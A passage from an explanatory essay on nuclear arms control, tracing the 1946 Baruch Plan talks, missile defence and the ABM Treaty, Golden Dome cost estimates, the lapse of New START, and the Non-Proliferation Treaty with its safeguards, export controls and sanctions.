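President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Truman made the appointment partly to reassure Congress. In Wu's account, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had stated in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards. Lilienthal's consultants declined to go on working under Baruch, partly because they wanted to stay free to criticise his policies.

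Baruch kept most of their design in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), but he made two important changes.

First, Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch insisted that no veto protect violators of this treaty, because a bomb might be ready before the Security Council had finished debating.

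Removing the veto in the Security Council probably added little protection. A veto could not have stopped the United States from acting on its own, and the consultants had already assumed that countries would respond to a warning "alone or in concert". A fixed penalty might have deterred some violators, but removing the veto gave the Soviet government a strong reason to reject the plan.

Baruch's second change was to specify when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee had deliberately left the timing open, and noted that the plan did not require the country to stop at the outset. Under Baruch's proposal, American production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

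### The Soviet proposal

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) called for a ban on atomic weapons. Countries would destroy existing bombs within three months, and each would pass laws to punish its own violators. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to make sure countries complied. Gromyko opposed any change to the veto. Wu quotes a historian who thought this was hardly a plan, because the Soviet statements were deliberately vague about what form control would take.

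N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that at the end of July Gromyko told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. He also said that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself. The newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal* said that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded to the case for a ban by listing earlier bans that had failed, including the ban on poisoning wells.

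The table compares the two sequences. The American stages are approximate, because Baruch left their timing to the treaty.

| Step | American plan | Who bears the risk | Soviet proposal | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States shares some theory so that others can judge the plan | United States, slightly | All countries promise not to make or use atomic weapons | United States, the only country with any |
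| 2 | The authority surveys and takes control of uranium everywhere | Soviet Union | The United States destroys its bombs within three months | United States |
| 3 | The authority runs dangerous plants in several countries, and no one can veto punishment | Mainly the Soviet Union | Countries agree on inspection, and the Security Council can punish violators, subject to the veto | United States |
| 4 | The United States stops making bombs and gives up its stockpile | United States | – | – |

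Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign geologists and lost control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and might still be making more. If the plan had collapsed during this transition, the United States would have been ahead, and the American consultants openly assured their government that it would be in "a favorable position."

The Soviet proposal put nearly all the risk on the United States, although less than the table suggests. Gromyko wanted to ban bombs but not the plants that made their material. The Americans would have kept their factories and experience, and could probably have rebuilt their arsenal faster than the Soviet Union could build its first bomb.

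### The vote and the Soviet test

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn, at least on paper. Cables from Stalin's personal files, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how this happened. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed, though the veto remained.

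The commission's draft findings held that a ban could not protect complying countries unless it was part of a treaty with a comprehensive system of control, as the Wilson Center's translation of a Soviet cable (1946) shows. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

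The plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy. Delegates kept talking, admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and suspended the discussions in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August.

### Why it failed

One explanation is that the terms were unacceptable. Wu favours a version of this, drawing on published documents and on Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. She finds that American officials relied too much on a technically sound system of control and paid too little attention to what the Soviet government needed. Her best evidence is the argument inside Acheson's committee over the stages. The consultants had not wanted to write about the stages because they feared this would imply distrust. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project,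 wanted them to be as explicit as possible, to show where Americans would stand if someone "doublecrossed them". The consultants gave in and added a section on the stages.

Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection also fits this explanation. A survey for uranium would have shown the Americans much about Soviet territory and industry when only the United States had atomic bombs to use against the Soviet Union.

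The second explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. Western historians had little evidence about this until sources opened up in the late 1980s. Before then, Holloway recalls in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he had only official statements, opaque military writings and what the US government chose to release. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In his Wilson Center essay, Holloway reads the cables of 1946 as an effort to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and cautions that they do not show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. He also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

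Gromyko's recollection is less conclusive than it appears, because he went on to say that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If that was Stalin's reason, he may have been unwilling to stop under any conditions, or he may have been willing to stop if the United States did too, as in the stag hunt. The cables don't resolve this, because they show his response to Baruch's terms. The United States never offered to halt production in exchange for an early uranium survey, so there is no record of how he would have answered that offer.

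A third view is that neither side sincerely wanted international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Both governments continued their atomic weapons programmes throughout the talks. A Los Alamos National Laboratory article quotes the view that Truman did not really support a pact with the Soviets to give up the bomb. But the charge of insincerity seems unfair to the consultants, who spent seven weeks on the problem and said they had begun as sceptics. It fits the officials above them better, since those officials could support the plan knowing that the United States would give up nothing important until the end.

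The second explanation has the strongest evidence if it is narrowed to the claim that Stalin would probably have refused any terms the US Senate would have approved. Easier terms might have tested his willingness to agree, but Congress was already worried about disclosing too much.

### Who disarms first

Two countries that both have atomic bombs can each give up some in return for the other doing the same. In 1946 the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had only a programme to build them, so they could not make that trade. Each government proposed a sequence of steps in which the other would take the larger risk first.

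Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small ones suggests a compromise. The United States could have stopped making new bombs when the uranium survey began and kept its existing ones until the authority was running the plants. The Acheson–Lilienthal report did not rule this out. The Soviet Union would still have faced an American stockpile, but one that was no longer growing.

Bush's argument for moving slowly shows why even this would have been difficult. The United States had quickly sent its soldiers home after the war while the Soviet Union kept a large army, and American officials relied on the bomb to make up the difference. An agreement covering only atomic weapons would therefore have changed the balance in all other weapons. Baruch went further, saying that before a country gave up its "winning weapons" it needed a guarantee against other weapons and perhaps against war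 itself, a condition that, taken literally, no arms agreement could meet.

### Whether control is easier with a single holder

The 2026 forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* argues that the Soviet test of 1949 effectively ended the chance to create a central atomic authority. There is a good technical reason to think so. An authority that controlled uranium from the start would know roughly how much anyone had mined. One that started later would have to rely on each country's records of past production, and a few hidden bombs could be decisive once everyone else had disarmed.

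Politically, a monopoly may make agreement harder, because the country with the weapon can hope to stay ahead and the country without it has the most to fear from inspectors. The United States had a monopoly for four years and reached no agreement. The superpowers later agreed to limit their nuclear forces when both had large arsenals, but this was much less ambitious than Baruch's proposal because both sides kept their weapons. It may be easier to agree on international ownership while only one country has the weapon, and on numerical limits once two countries have it.

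The negotiations of 1946 are also an imperfect test, because the race had already begun. The consultants wrote of an "already launched" atomic arms race, and Stalin's programme was under way before anyone had offered him a plan. If there was an easier time to negotiate, it was probably before Hiroshima. Bush and Conant argued during the war that only international agreements could provide security, but the United States did not bring the Soviet Union into the effort until December 1945.

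## Missile defence and the limits on US and Russian nuclear forces

After the 1946 plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without any agreed limit, and by the early 1960s each had missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour. Both governments worked on defences against those missiles, as a policy of defence first would suggest. In 1972 they agreed to give up nearly all missile defences, because each side's defences gave the other a reason to build more warheads.

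### The arithmetic of interception

An interceptor is a missile that tries to destroy an incoming warhead. If each one hits half the time, the chance that *n* interceptors all miss the same warhead is 0.5^*n*. Three interceptors give an 87.5 percent chance of a hit and four give about 94 percent, so a defender who wants at least a 90 percent chance has to fire four at each warhead. Against 100 warheads, that takes 400 interceptors, and about six warheads still get through.

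The attacker can respond by adding warheads.

| Warheads arriving | Interceptors | Interceptors per warhead | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 4 | about 6 |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 50 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5 | about 6 |

If the attacker adds 100 warheads, the number that get through rises from six to 50. The defender has to buy 600 more interceptors to bring it back down to six, so the defender can afford to keep up only if an interceptor costs less than a sixth as much as an extra warhead. For a 90 percent chance of stopping all of the original 100 warheads, the defender would need ten interceptors for each, or 1,000 in all.

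This model overstates the defence's effectiveness because it treats each miss as independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next three as well. John Pike and Peter Voth reported in *Disarmament Forum* (2000), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute, that the American interceptor of the time had hit its target in one of three tests. The first stage of the American plan was to have 20 interceptors against an attack of five warheads, which is also four per warhead.

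### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. Neither side attacks, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Jervis counts a shield over cities as offensive because it would work better against retaliation weakened by its owner's first strike than against a full attack.

Suppose a country has 400 of these interceptors and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival attacks first with all of them, the interceptors destroy about 200 and 800 get through, so the shield offers little protection. If the country instead strikes first and destroys 900 of the warheads on the ground, the rival can retaliate with only 100, and about six get through. The shield is therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first.

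Six nuclear explosions could still kill millions of people, and no sane government would count on interceptors working as planned the first time. But the rival's planners must allow for the possibility that the interceptors will work. To restore their ability to retaliate, they can build enough warheads that those surviving a first strike could overwhelm the defence. Judging by the arithmetic above, this is usually cheaper than building the defence.

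Defending missile silos rather than cities makes retaliation more certain, so it can make both sides safer. But the rival can't be sure that the radars for this defence won't later guide interceptors that protect cities.

### Early defences and multiple warheads

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a defence around Moscow whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads to make up for poor aim. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a thin nationwide defence against the small missile force that China was expected to build. In the same speech he argued that a heavier defence against the Soviet Union would only lead it to add missiles. In 1969 President Nixon changed the plan's main purpose to protecting American missile silos.

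Meanwhile, American engineers had developed a cheap way to overwhelm a defence. By putting several warheads on one missile, an attacker could add warheads without paying for more silos or submarines. After the missile's engines burn out, a small manoeuvring platform releases the warheads one at a time, each towards a different target. The military calls them multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The United States fielded a land-based missile with three warheads in 1970 and a submarine missile with about ten in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

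Multiple warheads also made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and its victim with 500. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The United States had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to preserve its ability to retaliate, but they made retaliation less certain for both sides.

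In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on these weapons that suited its own position. The American proposal banned testing, which the United States had nearly finished and the Soviet Union had barely started, and required on-site inspections. The Soviet proposal banned production but allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. As in 1946, the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze that kept it behind the United States.

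### The 1972 agreements

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles for five years.

| Agreement | What it capped | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Two defended areas on each side with 100 interceptors each, reduced to one area in 1974. No nationwide defence, and no interceptors at sea, in the air or in space | Research, early-warning radars on the borders, and defences against short-range missiles |
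| Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, at about 1,700 American and 2,360 Soviet | Warheads per missile, accuracy and bombers |

The Soviet Union kept its missile defence system around Moscow. The United States finished one site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

Neither agreement allowed inspections. Each side watched the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. This worked because silos are large and submarines take years to build in yards that a satellite can photograph. For missile defence, large radars were the most useful thing to watch. A nationwide defence needs them and they are slow to build, so seeing one under construction would give other countries years of warning. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia,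 where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down.

Satellite checks avoided the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since neither side had to let in inspectors who might learn its weaknesses. But governments could cap only what they could count by satellite, and satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. The agreements of the 1970s did not limit deployed warheads, as Woolf notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026). The number of long-range American warheads roughly doubled over the decade, mostly because new missiles carried several each.

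The ABM Treaty probably still helped, since nationwide missile defences on both sides would have given each a reason to add even more warheads. But the first missiles with multiple warheads had been deployed two years earlier, and no government was going to remove them just because the defence they were meant to defeat had disappeared.

### How much of the race missile defence explains

Missile defence cannot have caused most of the nuclear build-up. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, before either country had a working defence against long-range missiles, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, 14 years after the ABM Treaty. Many of the weapons were short-range ones for battlefield use in Europe, where NATO relied on them to offset a larger Soviet army. Rivalry between the armed services and pressure from arms manufacturers also added to the build-up.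 Missile defence had its clearest effect on the spread of missiles with multiple warheads, though American planners also wanted more warheads to cover more targets.

The later cuts also had political causes. Woolf points out that they came as relations between the two countries improved, and that both governments decided they needed fewer weapons before writing the lower numbers into treaties. The world total had fallen from a peak of about 70,000 weapons to an estimated 12,187 by January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and the rest were retired weapons waiting for dismantlement.

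One episode from the 1980s does support the view that missile defences obstruct cuts in nuclear weapons, although the planned defence delayed an agreement by only a few years. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against a large-scale nuclear attack, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, refused to agree to deep cuts in long-range missiles unless the United States confined the work to laboratories, and the talks broke down. The Soviet government later dropped this condition, and the two countries signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons in 1991. The Clinton administration ended Reagan's programme after ten years and $30 billion in spending, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026).

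### The case for a limited defence

Supporters of missile defence have a better argument for small systems than for large ones. A few dozen interceptors might stop a missile launched by accident or without authority, and no country's deterrent depends on such launches succeeding. They might also stop an attack by a country with only a handful of missiles. Pike and Voth describe the American plan of 2000 as a defence of this kind. It aimed to stop five warheads at first and up to 15 by 2015, eventually with 250 interceptors. That many interceptors would make little difference against thousands of Russian warheads.

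China, by contrast, had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States in 2000, so a shield that Americans considered limited could have stopped most or all of its retaliation. Whether a defence is limited depends on the size of the rival's arsenal, and a shield built against the smallest nuclear power will also worry the country with the next smallest arsenal.

Small arsenals can also grow. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) says the United States currently has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. If four are fired at each warhead, that is enough for 11 warheads. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads, though not all are for missiles that can reach the United States.

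### After the ABM Treaty

The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented his government from defending the country against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. A day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. The United States thus lost the prospect of a ban on these missiles, which early missile defences had encouraged.

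The predicted race to build more nuclear weapons did not follow. Weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the US and Russian presidents had signed a treaty to reduce each country's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and a 2010 treaty lowered the limit further. Russia instead worked on weapons that could evade missile defences. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several of these as a response to the American withdrawal, including the heavy Sarmat missile and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. SIPRI reports that another Sarmat test failed in 2025 and that Russia claimed a successful Burevestnik flight of over 14,000 kilometres.

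China's response to American missile defence is harder to interpret. China put multiple warheads on some of its older missiles, and its officials complained about American defences for years. But the large expansion of its nuclear arsenal became visible only around 2021, almost two decades after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Growing wealth and a sharper rivalry with the United States probably mattered as much as missile defence.

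### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, against attacks by ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Unlike the plan of 2000, it explicitly aims to counter the forces of Russia and China. The two countries warned in a joint statement in May 2025, quoted by Reason, that it could "provoke a regional and global arms race".

One argument for Golden Dome, made in the Atlantic Council article, is that the United States needs it to counter manoeuvrable and hypersonic weapons that Russia and China have built since 2002 and are now fielding. Russia says it developed such weapons because of American defences. If both accounts are right, Golden Dome is partly a response to weapons that Russia developed to counter earlier American defences.

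Trump said in May 2025 that the Golden Dome system would cost $175 billion and be complete within three years. The official estimate has since risen to $185 billion, with completion by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. In May 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Just over $1 trillion of this would be for acquisition, and interceptors in space would make up about 70 percent of the acquisition cost.

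Even this system's space layer, which CBO assumed would have 7,800 satellites, could stop at most ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*. It would need that many satellites because they keep moving in low orbit, and only a few would be close enough to reach a missile in the minutes while its engines burn. By CBO's figures, the space layer would cost roughly $70 billion for each missile it could stop at once. Stopping ten more missiles launched from the same area at the same moment would take about as many satellites again. China has already loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields, according to SIPRI.

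The system could need even more satellites. The American Physical Society estimated that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile might take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, as Wilkins reports in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026). CBO's design also includes 180 long-range interceptors on the ground, enough to engage 45 more warheads at four interceptors per warhead. CBO concluded that the whole system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

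General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". He may be right, since the Pentagon has published few details. In April he told Congress that he would not put space-based interceptors into production unless they were affordable, and the programme might rely on other kinds instead. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype space-based interceptors. By mid-May Congress had approved only about $24.4 billion for the whole programme, according to Hernandez (2026), in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense system estimated to cost a whopping $1.2T*.

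If secrecy prevents even the American government's budget office from knowing how large the shield will be, Russian and Chinese planners cannot know either. They are choosing forces that will serve for decades, so they have good reason to plan for the largest version. Golden Dome could therefore lead rivals to build more warheads even if most of it never goes into orbit.

### New START and its inspections

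New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. It came into force in February 2011, and in 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites had been unable to do in the 1970s. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year at short notice. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and the host opened its nose, though the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Each side also sent the other a detailed list of its forces twice a year, and inspectors could check their counts against it. Inspectors could detect cheating without learning much else, a balance that Coe and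 Vaynman consider rare. This balance was easier for these two countries to achieve than for most, because each had submarines at sea that no inspection could locate.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired almost six years later, on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

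### Whether restraint outlasted the treaty

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported that Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but that he called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a new one when it expired. Two days later, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal for both sides to keep to the limits for six months while they talked about a successor. They noted that the deal had no verification or agreed definitions, so neither side could tell whether the other was complying.

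It is unclear whether the United States and Russia agreed to keep observing the New START limits after the treaty expired. A short item in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026), reported that the two countries had agreed in February to observe the limits for at least six months. Kommersant's longer article, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described only a Russian promise to stay within the limits as long as the United States did. A source in the Russian foreign ministry told the newspaper that there were no contacts on the subject.

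The limits themselves may have held for those six months. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, told Kommersant in August that no public information showed the United States above 1,550 warheads, although it was preparing to expand. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a submarine can leave port with more warheads on its missiles without anyone outside noticing, and because adding warheads takes time. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told Hansler and Atwood that the United States was not ready to add them quickly. She thought Russia was much better prepared, because its warhead production lines were running. SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years.

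### China and the Shenzhen declaration

The main American argument for letting the limits lapse was China's growing arsenal. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. By about 2030 it could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by then, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country.

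Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council told Hansler and Atwood that the New START limits were too low to deter Russia and China together. In 2023 a bipartisan commission on which he served had advised that American forces must account for the possibility of "combined aggression" by both. This does not have to mean matching their combined total. A country needs enough surviving warheads to retaliate against both rivals, which may be far fewer than the two of them own. Matching the total would rule out a stable outcome. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none. Kimball and other critics of the decision warned of a three-way arms race, a danger that Richardson's equations also suggest.

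China has consistently refused to negotiate limits, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants any wider talks to cover Britain and France.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Its text, in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The first reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The other promises a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders gave no date for this dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* pointed out. Neither of the nuclear sentences mentions missile defence.

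The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to warn each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary promise by all three to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this because it is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it fills all its silos. Satellites could verify much of each country's compliance. But without inspections, each country could still put more warheads on the missiles it already had, a gap the 1972 agreement also had.

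## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the controls around it

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy said that month that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, because China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

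Kennedy was defending talks on a nuclear test ban when he warned that nuclear weapons might spread to as many as 25 states "unless we are successful". His warning was not a neutral forecast, so the gap between 25 and today's nine doesn't measure what policy achieved. NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear security, credits the treaty and the system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Yet most of the academic accounts reviewed in a Stanton Foundation memo treat the treaty as irrelevant or marginal. Both views may be partly right, because the treaty is one of several controls that act on different steps between wanting a bomb and having one.

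### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has 190 parties, according to *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty gives its members unequal duties. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but must not help anyone else get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology.

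BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* also describes a collective-security logic among the countries without nuclear weapons. In its simplest form, each country gives up the bomb partly because its neighbours do, as in the stag hunt. Kaplow (2014) tested a related idea using data on violations of nonproliferation rules, and found strong support for the view that states' compliance depends on the system's track record. That is plausible, but a single regional crisis could also cause several violations in a row without any state reacting to another's.

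The treaty mainly affects a government's decision to start a weapons programme. A member may legally build plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, as long as inspectors can check them, and it may leave the treaty on three months' notice. The NPT has no automatic penalties for violators, which Baruch had proposed in 1946, so serious cases go to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear states each have a veto.

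### Safeguards

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. They focus on plutonium and highly enriched uranium because these are the hardest parts of a bomb to make and to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing need large plants or give off detectable emissions, whereas a team could assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory.

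Inspectors treat a plant's material much as auditors treat cash:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors look for losses of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics consider these amounts too large, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

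Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to respond. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and a loss of low-enriched uranium within about a year, because low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. But a prepared government could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly check may come too late for the most dangerous materials.

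Accounting also becomes less useful as plants get bigger. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a typical measurement error of 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, with a 5 percent false alarm rate, inspectors would need to cut the error to about 2.7 kilograms, or 0.03 percent. They therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent stocktaking.

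These controls don't help if a country never declared the material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had a large secret enrichment programme that safeguards had mostly missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which is voluntary. Countries that adopt it report much more of their nuclear industry and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for traces of material, since a few particles can reveal undeclared enrichment.

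### Suppliers, guarantees and sanctions

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and on conditions for selling them. Each enforces these rules through its own export controls, which are laws that require permission to sell listed goods abroad. In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, because Iraq had bought machine tools and other equipment that the first list did not cover.

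Export controls slow countries trying to buy the means to produce bomb material, but they work less well against countries that can make their own equipment. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without foreign help.

Security guarantees give countries less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend about 30 allies in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Sanctions, or the threat of them, give countries another reason not to build them. American laws of 1976 and 1977 required the government, under certain conditions, to cut off aid to countries that imported enrichment or reprocessing technology.

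| Control | Step it blocks or slows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| NPT membership | Deciding to start | Three months' notice to leave |
| Basic safeguards | Taking material from civilian plants | Secret plants |
| Additional Protocol | Building secret plants | Voluntary |
| Export controls | Buying equipment to make bomb material | Home-made equipment and sellers outside the rules |
| Security guarantees | Wanting a bomb | Doubts about the protector |
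| Threat of sanctions | Deciding to start, and sometimes continuing | Countries with little to lose |

### South Korea's abandoned programme

Several of these controls played a part in South Korea. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have let it separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

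American officials discovered the plan by early 1975. They pressed France and Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor. They also urged Park's government to ratify the NPT, which it did that April, and warned that the reprocessing plant would put at risk both the wider security relationship and American financing for a nuclear power station. South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976.

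The threat to withdraw American protection was powerful because losing it would have left South Korea more exposed to the North than before it sought a bomb. Few other countries depend so heavily on the United States. South Korea remained interested in nuclear weapons after the contract was cancelled, so the pressure delayed its effort, and during that delay American troops stayed and the motive weakened.

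### What the statistics can show

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for the same effect in a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He concluded that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop weapons programmes already running, but that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting them.

Studies that count only imposed sanctions can understate how well a sanctions policy works, because they leave out the governments deterred by the threat. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 15 of them are deterred because they depend heavily on American trade or protection. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop only one. A study of the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy had kept 16 of the 20 governments from getting a bomb.

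Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so from then until about 2014, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. The rate fell from roughly one new programme every two years to one every 17. But the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and better intelligence arrived in the same period, so the decline cannot all be credited to sanctions. Miller's stronger evidence for sanctions is that countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to seek weapons. However, many of the most dependent countries were also allies under American protection, and may have held back because they felt safe.

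South Korea is an apparent exception to Miller's rule, since pressure stopped a programme that was already under way. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains such cases by arguing that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. In a roundtable on Miller's later book in ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s on convincing.

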